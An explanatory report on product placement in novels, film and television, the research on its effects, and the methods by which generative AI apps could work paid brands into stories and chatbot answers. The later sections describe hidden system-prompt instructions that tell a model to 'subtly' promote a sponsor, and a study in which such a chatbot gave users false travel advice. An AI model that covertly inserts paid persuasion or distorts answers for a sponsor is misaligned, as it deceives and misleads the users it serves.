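# Product placement and persuasive stories written by generative AI: how they work, what the evidence shows and how they are regulated

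## What product placement is, and what changes when software writes the story

Product placement is the inclusion of a brand in a story, film, programme or game in return for payment or some other benefit. It is routine in film and television but has always been rare in novels. Software that writes stories on request could change that, because a company could pay to appear in stories written for individual readers.

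Product placement overlaps with native advertising and sponsored content. Native advertising is paid content made to look like the unpaid content around it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, gives the example of an invented shoe company, Winged Mercury, that runs an ad in an online fitness magazine. The ad looks like one of the magazine's articles, and its training tips include wearing Winged Mercury shoes to prevent injuries. Sponsored content is a broader term for brands or brand messages that appear in editorial or entertainment content for compensation. It covers product placement, native advertising and some things that are neither, such as another FTC example in which Winged Mercury pays the same magazine for a picture feature on beautiful holiday spots that carries its logo but shows none of its shoes. The FTC's example of product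 placement is a video game whose characters wear one brand of sunglasses because its maker paid the developer.

Product placement puts a brand inside a story the audience came for, whereas a native advertisement is entirely an advertisement. This distinction is less clear in generated text. Menghua Wu, a computer scientist at MIT, and Yujia Bao of the consultancy Accenture treat any paid material that an AI system works into its answer as native advertising, and product placement as one form of it. *Advertising in AI systems* (Wu and Bao, 2025) gives the example of a coding assistant that uses a sponsor's software where a free alternative would do.

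### Paid brands in novels

Advertising inside fiction is older than film. John Newbery, an eighteenth-century English publisher of children's books, also sold a patent medicine, Dr. James's Fever Powder. In *The History of Little Goody Two-Shoes*, the heroine becomes an orphan because her father catches a fever in a place where nobody stocks the powder. The book was Newbery's most popular, with 29 editions between 1765 and 1800, according to *Marketing*, an NYU Press essay on selling children's literature. Newbery was promoting his own goods, so no sponsor paid him.

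Bill Fitzhugh, an American comic writer, may have been the first novelist to get something from an outside company for product placement. A character in his *Cross Dressing* (2000) drinks Scotch, so Fitzhugh approached the distiller Seagram, which gave him whisky in return for the placement.

The British novelist Fay Weldon turned the practice into a public controversy a year later with *The Bulgari Connection*. The Italian jeweller Bulgari wanted a book to give to guests at a party at Claridge's hotel for its new London shop. *Strange tale of the author, a jeweller and some novel product placement* (Usborne, 2001) reported that Weldon agreed, for an undisclosed sum, to write a short novel with at least a dozen favourable mentions of the company. She included far more and put the name in the title, because she did not want to sneak the brand in. Near the start, an estate agent called Barley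 Salt visits the Bulgari shop on Sloane Street and prepares to spend £18,000 on a present for his second wife. Guests at the party found the 750 printed copies on their tables.

Later accounts give a figure for the fee, such as the £18,000 for at least 12 mentions reported in the Booker Prizes' *Fay Weldon*. But reports from 2001 agree that the fee was undisclosed, and £18,000 is exactly what Salt means to spend in the novel, so somebody may have confused the two numbers. The real fee is best treated as unknown.

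The book ran into trouble when Weldon and her agent offered it to her regular publishers. HarperCollins took it in Britain, and Jane Friedman, HarperCollins's chief executive, called the deal "fantastic" and said it gave her ideas. Editors at Grove/Atlantic in New York at first refused to read the book, then relented, considered changing the title and finally kept it. Grove took no money from Bulgari, and its spokeswoman called the book "one of a kind". *Weldon's Bulgari Product Placement Raises Eyebrows* (Publishers Weekly, 2001) reported that editors were mostly cautious and literary agents mostly keen. One agent said he would like to see how the purists reacted if somebody offered them the money. Letty Cottin Pogrebin, president of the Authors Guild, said that such deals erode readers' confidence in "the authenticity of the narrative".

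Novelists worried most about control. Weldon insisted that Bulgari had given her complete freedom. Elizabeth McCracken doubted that a sponsor's tolerance would last. She imagined PepsiCo paying for a bottle in the Garden of Eden, which Cain then uses to kill his brother. She told Salon (*Your ad here*, 2001) that the company would surely complain that murder was not part of the agreement. Her concern applies even when a contract leaves the writer free, because a writer who hopes for another commission has reason to avoid scenes the sponsor would dislike.

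In comments published in Independent Publisher's *Faye Weldon Speaks Out*, Weldon later compared a commissioned novel to a painted portrait, since it is about the sitter and the commission need not harm the work. But she said she "might be a little sniffy about" someone adding product names to a finished book for money. The same magazine asked in 2002 whether authors deserved the same chance at promotional contracts as other artists, and 83% of respondents said yes. Those it quoted were mostly authors and publishers, who stood to gain, so the figure doesn't show what readers thought.

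Two clear cases of the kind of deal that Weldon disliked soon followed. Carole Matthews, a writer of popular women's fiction, replaced a handful of references to another manufacturer's car in *The Sweetest Taboo* (2004) with references to the Ford Fiesta, for a fee that she would not disclose. *Cathy's Book* (2006) drew far more anger, because its readers were teenagers. Sean Stewart and Jordan Weisman had finished the manuscript before an agent showed it to Procter & Gamble, which owned the make-up brand Cover Girl. In an early proof the heroine wears "a killer coat of Clinique #11 'Black Violet' lipstick". CJR's *Product Placements Move from Movies to Print* (2006) noted that in the final text the lipstick is Cover Girl's "Lipslicks in 'Daring'".

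Procter & Gamble paid no cash, but it promoted the novel on BeingGirl.com, its website for adolescent girls. Weisman said that the company's help gave bookshops and publishers the confidence to take a risk on an odd format, a mock diary with working phone numbers. KSL's *Authors strike deals to squeeze in a few brand names* reported that Commercial Alert, a campaign group against advertising, wrote to 305 book editors asking them not to review the novel, which it called an adjunct of a marketing campaign. David Steinberger, whose Perseus Books Group published it, replied in Publishers Weekly's *Isn't Getting Teens to Read a Good Thing?* (2006) that the copyright page disclosed the arrangement and that James Bond had his Aston Martin. The 2008 paperback left out the brand. Bird (2008), in *Fusenews*, reported the new wording, in which Cathy wears "a killer coat of lipstick".

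Two projects from 2014 show the range of what sponsors have bought since. Land Rover paid William Boyd, who had recently written a James Bond novel, a low six-figure sum for *The Vanishing Game*, a thriller of nearly 17,000 words that readers could download free. Boyd said the company had asked only that a Land Rover appear somewhere in an adventure story. But the sponsorship was obvious. According to The Spokesman-Review's *William Boyd writes Land Rover-sponsored book*, the logo sat at the top of the screen, and words such as "river" linked to pictures of the car or to true stories about its owners.

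Hillary Carlip's *Find Me I'm Yours*, an e-book tied to 33 websites, received $1.3 million from the sweetener brand Sweet'N Low. Its heroine paints her nails like the product's pink packets. When a colleague asks whether the sweetener is bad for her, she answers that researchers fed rats 2,500 packets a day and that regulators still found no link to cancer in people. The Christian Science Monitor's *Would you read a book sponsored by Sweet'NLow?* treated the integration as a sign of Carlip's inventiveness. The novelist Gretchen Shirm found it troubling, and in Overland's *The push* she added that Carlip's promotional website did not appear to disclose the sponsor. Her objection is stronger because the dialogue, unlike a lipstick shade named in a diary, makes a health claim for the sponsor through a character readers are supposed to like.

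### The limits of a printed placement

Product placement is a much larger business in film and television. The research firm PQ Media put worldwide spending on paid placement at $2.2 billion for 2005, or $6 billion including barter and promotional deals. But a sponsor works under much the same constraints in either medium.

Conventional product placement shows the same version to everyone in a market. Every buyer of *The Bulgari Connection* read about the same necklace, including buyers who could never afford it. The makers of *Demolition Man* (1993) replaced Taco Bell with Pizza Hut for audiences abroad, who did not know Taco Bell, but everyone in a given market still saw the same restaurant.

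The parties also settle the placement before publication, so the sponsor can know what it is getting. Procter & Gamble's colours had to be in the text when the book went to the printer. After that, the text could change only in a reprint or new edition. Slate's *The Earthling* joked in 2001 that Bobbie Ann Mason, whose fiction often mentions Kmart, could threaten to switch to Wal-Mart at the next reprint and start a bidding war. Cover Girl stayed in *Cathy's Book* until there was a new edition.

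Finally, conventional product placement involves a contract and a published text that can be checked against it. The terms are often secret, as Weldon's fee was, but a court or regulator can demand to see them. Critics of *Cathy's Book* could compare the proof with the finished novel and point to the change in the lipstick.

### A story for one reader

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly choosing a likely next token, which is a word or part of a word. It learns which tokens are likely by training on a very large body of text. Each choice also depends on the reader's request, any instructions from the company that runs the app, and the words so far, so a change in any of these can change the story. Most systems also add some randomness, so the same request can produce two different stories. A text agent is a language model that somebody has set up to write or converse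 on their behalf towards a goal, such as an assistant on a shop's website that answers questions and tries to close a sale.

People already ask chatbots for fiction. In *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of these requests, about half of the fiction prompts were for fan fiction, which borrows characters from existing works. Users can specify the couple, the characters' temperaments and their clothes. In *AI slop stories are spoiling the childhood*, Sarwar (2026) describes older relatives giving small children printed, personalised storybooks written by AI.

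This report will return to the following invented example. A reader opens a story app and asks for a detective story set in a rainy port. Harbour Coffee, an invented company, has paid the app to appear in its stories. The detective meets her informant in a Harbour Coffee shop, warms her hands on the cup and notices something about the man at the next table. A coffee shop fits easily into this setting, but would be much harder to fit into a story about a school of wizards.

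The first limit to disappear is that every reader gets the same version. Another reader who asks for a detective story the same evening may get a Harbour Coffee kiosk at a railway station, or no coffee at all. The app could also tailor the placement, which means changing it to suit one person, using what it knows about the reader. Wu and Bao distinguish static advertisements, which look the same to every viewer, from generative ones, such as the Harbour Coffee cup, which a system writes in response to both the user's request and the sponsor's material.

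Harbour Coffee and the app can agree a price and some conditions in advance, but the sentence that mentions the cup isn't written until a reader asks for the story. Wu and Bao expect that platforms will need to insert paid recommendations in real time, for each interaction, much as search engines auction advertising space. Sponsors also lose the chance to check each mention. Procter & Gamble could check a shade of lipstick on the page, but nobody at Harbour Coffee can read every story before a reader does. McCracken's joke about Cain becomes a practical problem here, because in this genre the poison may be in the sponsor's coffee.

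The sponsor can also change without a new edition. If Harbour Coffee stops paying on Tuesday, the detective in a story generated on Wednesday can drink a rival's coffee. Software can even add the brand after the text is written. In *PILA*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a separate module that rewrites a finished AI answer to include a sponsor, without changing the model that produced the answer.

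A regulator could still demand the contract, which would show that Harbour Coffee had paid and perhaps what it had asked for, but there would no longer be a single text that anyone could buy and check. Wu and Bao point out that generated output varies with the prompt and with chance, so an inspector may struggle to reproduce a breach or even confirm one. They propose a record that traces each token of the output to the source that contributed to it. A company that also kept every story its app wrote would know more about its placements than any publisher has, including who read which sentence, but outsiders would see only what the company let them see.

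AI companies already sell advertising alongside generated answers. Placing a brand inside a generated story, such as a branded coffee cup in a detective's hand, would go much further. How much this would matter depends on three questions. The first is whether a brand in a story changes what readers remember, prefer or buy, and whether a story written by a program does this as well as one written by a novelist. The second is whether readers would know that somebody had paid for the placement, and whether a label would help them. The third is whether it is allowed under advertising law, which legislators and regulators wrote for messages that stay the same long enough to be examined.

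## What product placement has done to audiences

Researchers have studied product placement for about thirty years, mostly in film and television. They have measured whether people remember the brand, like it more, and choose or buy it. Placements generally have a strong effect on memory and a much weaker one on liking and buying. Medical researchers have separately studied whether smoking in films leads adolescents to start smoking.

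The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of earlier studies. In *The effectiveness of brand placements*, Babin, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) found strong effects on people's memory of the placement. They found positive but small or modest effects on brand salience (how readily a brand comes to mind), attitude towards the brand, and purchase intentions or choices. Placements did better on memory, attitude and purchase when the brand mattered to what happened in the story.

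Psychologists have a rough convention for calling effects "small" or "large". Suppose that some people watch a programme with a placement and others watch it without. If the placement had no effect, half of the people who saw it would like the brand more than the average person who did not. A small effect raises that share to about 58%, and a large one to about 79%. By that standard, a typical placement barely changes most viewers' opinion of the brand, although a sponsor who reaches millions of people may still find the difference worth paying for.

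Faults in the individual studies also affect a pooled average. In many placement experiments, students watch one programme once and answer questions soon afterwards. Journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that finds nothing, which can push the average up. The small effects on attitude and purchase may therefore be smaller still outside the laboratory.

### Memory

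The strong effect on memory is less impressive than it sounds. A typical test asks people which brands appeared in the programme. People who watched a version without the brand can only guess, so almost any placement that viewers notice will produce a strong effect.

Audiences remember prominent placements better. A placement is prominent when the brand is the focus of attention, as when a character holds the product up to the camera. Van Reijmersdal's *Brand Placement Prominence* lists ten studies of film, television and games that linked prominence to better memory. Babin and colleagues also found that prominence improved memory, but it did not make placements more persuasive.

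Viewers can also remember brands without giving a programme their full attention. In *Subtitling vs. Dubbing and Original Version*, Noschang (2024) let 2,302 people choose a sitcom episode and then asked them about the brands in it. Those who did other things while watching remembered the brands about as well as those who did not. Noschang also filmed 274 viewers, who looked away from the screen for an average of about two minutes of a twenty-minute programme. But the viewers chose whether to multitask, so those who did may have been people who can follow a sitcom while doing something else, such as cooking.

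Noschang's review of earlier research covered 320 hypotheses, research questions and results about the effects of placements. The two most common subjects were recall of the brand and attitude towards it. Much of the research has therefore been about recall, which has little value to a sponsor unless it leads to something else.

### Attitude and plot connection

A placement that viewers remember can even work against the sponsor. *Investigating the Effectiveness of Product Placements in Television Shows* (Russell, 2002) reports a controlled experiment that varied whether a brand was shown or spoken and how closely it was connected to the plot. A placement was congruent if these two features suited each other, as when a character named a brand that mattered to the story, or when a brand that didn't matter appeared in the background. It was incongruent if they didn't, as when a character made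 a point of naming a brand that had nothing to do with the story.

Viewers remembered the incongruent placements better, but the congruent ones did more to improve their attitude to the brand. Russell argues that incongruent placements seem out of place, so viewers notice them and discount them. A sponsor who judged placements by recall alone would therefore choose the less persuasive ones. In the Harbour Coffee story, an informant who says "Meet me at Harbour Coffee at nine" names the brand as part of the plot. If a detective stopped to praise the beans, the placement would probably be easier to remember but less persuasive.

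Researchers disagree about how often a prominent placement backfires. Van Reijmersdal concluded in 2009 that prominence can damage attitudes in certain circumstances, whereas the 2021 meta-analysis found no significant backlash on average. Both can be true, because an average across many programmes can hide a few in which the brand irritated viewers. *A new branch of advertising*, a 2009 quantitative review of 57 studies, found that audiences' existing opinions about placement and advertising also affect their reactions.

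Knowing about product placement does not seem to make people immune to it. Margaret Campbell, a marketing professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, and her colleagues showed people a sitcom in which a breakfast cereal appeared for a few seconds. According to CU Boulder's *Covert product placements in TV shows increase consumers' memories and brand attitudes* (2013), the power of such placements surprised the researchers, because most Americans already know that companies pay for them.

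### Influence without memory

People can also come to like a brand they don't remember seeing. In *At the Roots of Product Placement*, high-school students watched an excerpt from popular films containing several brands. Students who had seen a brand liked it more than those who had not, and this did not seem to depend on whether they recognised it from the film. Van Reijmersdal thought the pattern general enough to call it a law of brand placement.

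The explanation begins with two kinds of memory. People use explicit memory when they try to recall something, while implicit memory is an effect of past experience that appears without any attempt to recall it. A reader of the Harbour Coffee story might be unable to say which café the detective visited, yet name Harbour Coffee a week later when asked to list coffee brands.

Psychologists usually explain why implicit memory leads to liking by how easily people process things they have encountered before. A name that somebody has seen recently is slightly easier to read and to think of. People tend to take this ease as a sign that the thing is good or familiar, unless they remember the placement and can attribute the ease to advertising and correct for it. This helps explain why Russell's most memorable placements were less persuasive.

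But forgetting is hard to prove, because a person who fails to pick a brand out of a list may still have a faint memory of it that a more sensitive test would detect. The safer conclusion is that asking people whether they noticed a placement doesn't show whether it affected them.

### Brands in written fiction

Most of this research used film and video, where a brand can appear in the background while viewers watch something else. In written fiction, readers have to read the brand's name to get through the sentence. Fewer experiments have used written fiction, but they are closer to the Harbour Coffee case.

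*Exposure to Product Placement in Text Can Influence Consumer Judgments* (Storm and Stoller, 2014) reports five experiments in which people read three short stories containing several brand names, then unexpectedly had to rate how likely they were to buy each brand on a list. Readers gave higher ratings to brands from the stories than to other brands, even when the researchers had warned them about product placement beforehand and even if they said they disliked the practice. In some conditions the effect was weaker for familiar brands.

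The size of the effect depends on how researchers present the choice. *The Effects of Product Placement in Fictitious Literature on Consumer Purchase Intention* reports three sets of experiments in which people read a short story and then chose between two identical products with different brand names. The story made no significant difference when the choice appeared as pictures, but when it appeared as text, people chose the brand from the story more often and more quickly. Readers recognised the brands equally well in both formats, so memory could not explain the difference.

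One likely reason is that reading a name makes it easier to read that name again but helps less with a picture of the packet. The researchers took their results as a sign that placement in text has limits, since supermarket shoppers mostly look at packets. Those limits may matter less for people who buy from a written list of search results or ask a chatbot what to order.

*Product Placement*, a thesis on brands in a novel, also found that the result depended on the test. Readers showed implicit memory for the brands when they completed words from their first few letters or named examples of a type of product. The novel did not affect their preferences when they had to choose between brands, but it did affect their choices in a shopping-list task. Readers recalled prominent mentions more easily than subtle ones, but prominence did not affect the shopping-list choices.

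Repeating a brand's name helps only in some cases. In *Brand placement repetition in a fictional text* (2017), people read a complete published short story in which the researchers varied how often a brand appeared and whether readers already knew it. Repetition had no effect for a familiar brand. It improved attitudes to an unfamiliar one, but only among readers who were both fairly absorbed in the story (narrative transportation) and fairly inclined to enjoy thinking things through (need for cognition).

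*Brand placement in text* compared brands named in dialogue with brands named in narration, both straight after reading and two weeks later. Readers with a high need for cognition, who tend to enjoy thinking, liked the brand less at both times if it had appeared in dialogue. Their purchase intentions were also lower, but the difference was significant only after two weeks. Few other experiments have checked whether an effect lasts.

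None of these studies measured actual purchases. Readers came across the brands in one sitting, then rated them or made choices that cost them nothing. People are poor at predicting what they will buy, and a preference measured minutes after a story may fade before the next trip to the shops. The experiments do show that a brand name in fiction can shift preferences, particularly for a brand that readers don't know, but sales data would be needed to show whether it increases sales.

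### Sales

Two studies compared television placements with the sales records of American shops. Both had to express exposure as a number. They took the percentage of households in an area that watched the programme and multiplied it by the number of seconds the brand was on screen or in the dialogue, divided by 30, the length of a standard commercial:

exposure = percentage of households watching × (seconds ÷ 30)

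For example, in an episode of the reality show *The Simple Life* in December 2003, Paris Hilton held a packet of Marlboro cigarettes for eight seconds. About 7.5% of Chicago households with a television were watching, so Marlboro's exposure there was 7.5 × 8/30, or about 2 points. The researchers then added each week's exposure to the exposure from earlier weeks, which they reduced by 10% for every week that had passed, so a placement counted for half as much after about six and a half weeks.

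*Product Placement Effects on Store Sales* (Mummalaneni, Wang and colleagues, 2019) applied this measure to fizzy drinks and coffee over 80 weeks from December 2003. It reported elasticities, the percentage change in sales that goes with a 1% change in exposure. For the big brands of ordinary and diet cola, the elasticity was about 0.08 for placements and about 0.01 for television commercials, so 10% more exposure to placements went with about 0.8% more sales. For coffee, placements had roughly no effect, while commercials had an elasticity of about 0.05.

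The cola result suggests that placements did more than commercials, but the researchers counted only spot commercials, which companies buy one local market at a time, and left out national ones. The coffee result is also shaky, because Maxwell House, one of the two main brands, had placements in only nine of the 80 weeks. That result should not worry Harbour Coffee much. Coca-Cola and Pepsi are already very familiar, so their gains are hard to reconcile with the experiments in which familiar brands benefited least.

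A bigger difficulty with sales data is that placements are not random. A company may buy them when it expects to sell more anyway, and popular brands turn up on screen because they are popular. In *Show and Sell*, Goli, Mummalaneni and colleagues (2022) studied 15 cigarette brands in 2,078 shops between December 2003 and July 2006. Before they allowed for differences between brands, shops and seasons, the elasticity was 0.987, which would mean that 10% more exposure brought nearly 10% more sales. Allowing for those differences reduced it to 0.026, or about 0.25% more sales.

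The smaller figure is much more credible because the researchers compared areas that got the same placements but had different shares of people watching. Each programme aired nationwide, so they could test whether a brand sold better where more people happened to see it. They got similar results when they repeated the analysis with neighbouring counties on either side of a border between television markets. Given these estimates, the claim by advocates and consultants that the series *Mad Men* raised sales of Lucky Strike by 43% looks very doubtful.

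Rival brands gained nearly as much as the brand on screen, with an elasticity of 0.020. Seeing Marlboro seems to have increased people's desire to smoke more than their preference for Marlboro. Goli and colleagues estimated that replacing every branded cigarette on television with an unbranded one would cut total cigarette sales by less than 2%, whereas removing all smoking from the screen would cut them by about 7%. If the same held for coffee, Harbour Coffee would be paying partly to advertise its competitors. But cigarettes are addictive, and seeing one may trigger a craving in a way that seeing a café does not.

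A company cannot time a scripted television placement to match a sudden rise in demand or aim it at one city, which also made the researchers' data easier to interpret. A story app could do both. Its sales records would then be harder to interpret, because the readers who saw the brand might already have been likely to buy it. But the app could also run a cleaner test than a television network could, by leaving the brand out of a random half of its stories.

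Online behaviour is a quicker measure of product placement's effects than sales, but a less direct one. *Measuring the Impact of Product Placement with Brand-related Social Media Conversations* (Fossen and Schweidel, 2019) covers nearly 3,000 placements of 99 brands in the autumn 2015 television season. Prominent placements, especially spoken ones, were associated with more online talk about the brand and more visits to its website, though there were signs of diminishing returns. In *Measuring impact of product placement* (2019), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, Schweidel warned that a placement that interferes with the plot could distract or irritate viewers.

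### Share prices

Investors' reactions give another estimate of what placements are worth. Event studies measure the abnormal return, which is the difference between a company's share return over a few days and the return predicted from the wider market's movement. In *The Worth of Product Placement in Successful Films*, Wiles and Danielova (2009) examined 126 placements in successful films from 2002 and found an average abnormal return of 0.89% around the film's opening.

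That is a very large gain for a few seconds on screen. For a company worth $10 billion, it would be $89 million, about twice the value of Heineken's $45 million deal to appear in the James Bond film *Skyfall*. Part of the gain may come from other marketing, because returns were higher when the company also ran advertisements tied to the film. The sample consisted of successful films, but a sponsor who signs before filming cannot know whether the film will succeed. The gain also reflects investors' guesses about future sales.

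Returns were lower for films that absorbed their audiences, which seems to conflict with the finding that repetition helped an unfamiliar brand among absorbed readers. The results may differ because a viewer caught up in a film can overlook a bottle at the edge of the screen, while an absorbed reader still reads every brand name.

Other event studies give less reason for confidence. Karniouchina, Uslay and Erenburg looked at films from four decades and found that the gains first rose and then declined. *The Short-run Effects of Product Placements in Blockbuster Movies*, a student thesis, covered 163 placements in 18 films, including several from the *Twilight* and *Iron Man* series, and found a positive effect that was not statistically significant. The appearance of the striking result in a leading journal and the null result in a thesis is consistent with publication bias, though two studies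 cannot prove it. The placement researcher Balasubramanian said in Marketplace's *When products are the stars of Hollywood films* (2023) that a 1% gain was "not to be scoffed at" but that others needed to replicate such studies before anyone generalised from them.

### Smoking in films

Research on smoking in films is the best evidence that fiction can change what people do as well as what they say. Unlike research on product placement, it concerns a habit more than a brand, and it measures exposure over years of watching films rather than from one story. Much of the smoking on screen also appears without payment, because a 1998 legal settlement barred American tobacco companies from paying for placements.

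Dalton and colleagues (2003), in *Effect of viewing smoking in movies on adolescent smoking initiation*, surveyed 3,547 Americans aged 10 to 14 who had never tried smoking. They asked each child which films they had seen from a list of 50 popular ones, drawn at random from a larger pool, and used the answers to estimate how much smoking the child had seen in films. They reached 2,603 of the children again 13 to 26 months later. Among the quarter who had seen the most smoking in films, 17% had tried smoking, compared with 3% of the quarter who had seen the least.

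Much of that gap came from other differences between the children. After adjusting for these, the researchers found that the most exposed children were 2.71 times as likely to have started smoking as the least exposed, with a margin of error from 1.73 to 4.25. The link was stronger among children whose parents did not smoke. Dalton and colleagues attributed 52% of the new smoking in the group to films, but that figure assumes that the adjustment removed every other cause.

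Later studies found a smaller effect. *Impact of Smoking and Vaping in Films on Smoking and Vaping Uptake* (Hassanein, Barker and colleagues, 2022) pooled 11 studies that followed 28,554 adolescents who had not smoked at the start. Those with high exposure to smoking in films had a 39% higher risk of starting. The results varied widely, with an increase of 21% in American studies and 73% elsewhere. In seven of the 11 studies, the risk rose with the amount of smoking seen, as one would expect if films were a cause. Hassanein and colleagues found no clear sign of publication bias and rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate.

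The main objection is that the same personality might lead a child both to watch films with a lot of smoking and to smoke. A rebellious 13-year-old is more likely to see films meant for adults. *Movie Smoking and Youth Initiation* reports that 71% of the top R-rated films of 2010 contained tobacco imagery, against 31% of those with milder ratings, so a child who sees a lot of smoking also sees a lot of other adult material. But many of the studies adjusted for sensation seeking, and some found a greater effect among children otherwise at low risk, which is hard to explain by rebelliousness.

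Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who sees what. Several have found that smoking scenes increase smokers' urge to smoke and how much they then smoke. *Effect of Viewing Smoking Scenes in Motion Pictures on Subsequent Smoking Desire* reported a similar immediate effect among male adolescents in South Korea, with stronger cravings in impulsive boys. These experiments measure an urge on the same day, so they cannot show who takes up smoking. The long-term studies measure that, but they cannot assign children to films.

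This combination persuaded the US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, whose 2012 report concluded that smoking in films causes young people to start smoking. Surgeon General (2014) repeated the conclusion and cited further evidence. It also notes that young people see about three times as much smoking in PG-13 films as in R-rated ones, because they watch far more PG-13 films.

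Some critics still reject the link between smoking in films and teenage smoking. *Teen smoking unconnected to cinematic smoking*, from the American think tank R Street, calls it illusory, based on official figures for both. But taxes, prices and bans also affect how many teenagers smoke, so national figures can fall even if films encourage some children to smoke. *What is Learned from Longitudinal Studies of Advertising and Youth Drinking* cites a survey of 447 American films of the 1990s, which found that smoking was no more common than in real life and that smokers were often villains. This is fair evidence against the claim that Hollywood exaggerates smoking, but children can also pick up the habit from accurate portrayals.

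## How a paid brand gets into generated text

A film company has months to negotiate a placement, shoot it and show it to the sponsor, but a story app has only a few seconds to choose an advertiser, write the brand into the text and work out a price. Researchers have proposed several ways of doing each of these steps, nearly all for chatbots that answer questions. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) reports that, as of May 2026, none of the companies behind the main AI assistants had disclosed an open auction for putting sponsors into the generated text itself. The ads those companies sell are mostly separate, labelled units.

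### Choosing the advertiser

The app first has to find advertisers that suit the text. It usually does this by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. Passages with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so the app can compare the embedding of the reader's request with that of every ad on file and pick the closest.

Matching ads to requests works badly when people and advertisers describe things differently. Someone might ask a chatbot how to improve their analytical writing, while the ad that would suit them describes "an AI-powered grammar checker and style editor". *AdSteer* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by labelling each ad with short phrases that describe what a user might be trying to do. For Harbour Coffee, one phrase might be "somewhere to meet late at night".

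The request may also contain nothing related to the product, even when the draft does. A request for a detective story set in a rainy port doesn't mention coffee, but in the draft an informant might suggest a café, where a coffee brand could appear. *GEM-Bench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that in chatbots, matching ads to the drafted answer worked slightly better than matching them to the question. For search queries such as "cheap running shoes", which already name a type of product, matching ads to the query worked marginally better.

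Several advertisers may fit, so the app also needs to consider how much each will pay. Search engines let advertisers bid on keywords, but a conversation has no fixed keywords, and asking for bids on each conversation could show advertisers what people had typed. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that advertisers bid in advance on "genres", such as hotels or airlines. The platform then estimates how well each genre fits each gap in the text and multiplies the bid by the fit. This protects users' privacy but makes bids less precise. A budget airline, for example, would pay much more to reach a family looking for cheap seats than to reach an executive looking for business class, but it can make only one bid on "airlines".

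Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues (2024), in *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation*, designed a segment auction, which sells one stretch of text at a time. A segment can be a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. The software multiplies each advertiser's bid by its relevance, which stands for how likely the user is to click on the ad, and gives each advertiser a chance of winning in proportion to the result:

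chance of winning = (bid × relevance) ÷ (sum of bid × relevance for all advertisers)

Suppose that a bank, Harbour Coffee and an umbrella maker all want to appear in the scene where the detective meets her informant.

| Advertiser | Bid | Relevance | Score | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 26% |
| Harbour Coffee | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 52% |
| Umbrella maker | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 22% |

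The bank bids the most but is half as likely to be chosen as Harbour Coffee, because a bank has little to do with the scene. The randomness is deliberate. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that the rule maximises a measure of the advertisers' combined benefit that falls to zero if any of them has no chance of being chosen, so it balances finding the best match against giving every advertiser a chance.

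### Hidden instructions to the model

The simplest way to get a brand into generated text is to tell the model to include it. Apps normally send the model a system prompt with each request, a set of instructions that the user does not see. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), a study of advertising in chatbots, put a product and its web address into this prompt and told the model to "subtly and smoothly mention the following product/brand in a positive light" when the topic was relevant, and to personalise the promotion. The model returns a single text, usually with the brand in it.

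Hu and colleagues compared a chatbot that worked this way with software that adds the ad to a finished answer. A second language model scored the answers from 0 to 90 on several qualities. The table gives results for 100 chatbot requests about travel, recipes and software.

| Method | Answers with an ad | Accuracy | Naturalness | Trust | Tokens generated before the user sees the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
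| Hidden instruction | 96% | 62 | 53 | 55 | 457 |
| Ad inserted into a finished answer | 100% | 80 | 47 | 69 | 411 |
| Ad inserted, then the answer rewritten | 100% | 80 | 62 | 70 | 850 |

The hidden instruction damaged accuracy and trust the most. When a user asked how to get from Zürich's main station to a local shopping centre, the chatbot recommended Megabus, a long-distance coach company that does not serve Zürich. The answer with an inserted and rewritten ad gave the right tram lines and then suggested a route-planning app. Hu and colleagues blame the instruction to appeal to the user and promote the product, which they say led the model to write like a salesman.

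The method is also hard to control, because it leaves the model to determine when a mention is appropriate. Only 66% of answers to a set of ten humanities questions contained an ad.

Hu and colleagues also asked 118 people to rate a sample of the answers. Their ratings broadly agreed with the rating model's, and they too preferred the inserted and rewritten ads on nearly every quality. But a small model wrote the answers, and a stronger one would probably follow the same instruction less awkwardly. The study compared ways of advertising only with one another, so its scores don't show how much an ad lowers an answer's quality compared with having no ad.

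Fiction depends less on accuracy and more on smooth transitions. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *NaiAD*, a collection of 58,999 texts with ads in them, note that directly telling a model to insert an ad often produces an abrupt transition. They got better results by asking the model to plan a link between the request and the brand before writing. They grouped these plans by meaning and found four kinds of link, based on shared values, a shared style, an emotional need, or a similar kind of care and skill. In the detective story, a model could link Harbour Coffee through emotion, by making the hot cup the only comfort in the detective's evening, or through skill, by having her notice that the barista works as patiently as she does.

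### Adding the ad to a finished text

An app can avoid the salesman problem by having the model write the text with no sponsor in mind and adding the ad afterwards. The software then has to find the gap where an ad will do least harm. Hu and colleagues measured this by comparing how similar the two sentences on either side of the gap are to each other with how similar they are to the ad:

disturbance = similarity of the two neighbours − average similarity of the ad to each neighbour

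If two neighbouring sentences have a similarity of 0.7, and the ad's similarities to them are 0.5 and 0.6, the disturbance is 0.7 minus their average, 0.55, which is 0.15. The software tries each candidate ad in each gap between sentences and picks the combination with the lowest disturbance.

An ad inserted at the best point in the text still reads like an ad, which is why the second row of the table has the lowest score for naturalness. Having the model rewrite the text makes the ad fit more naturally, but the model then writes roughly twice as many tokens, so the reader waits longer. When Hu and colleagues increased the number of ads from one to five, every measure of user satisfaction fell steadily, while the score for clicks rose at first and then declined.

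Xu and colleagues designed their software to insert the advertiser's text word for word between passages that it leaves unchanged. A platform can therefore check every ad in advance, mark it clearly as advertising, and be sure the model has not invented a claim about the product. The quality of the result depends on finding a suitable place for the ad.

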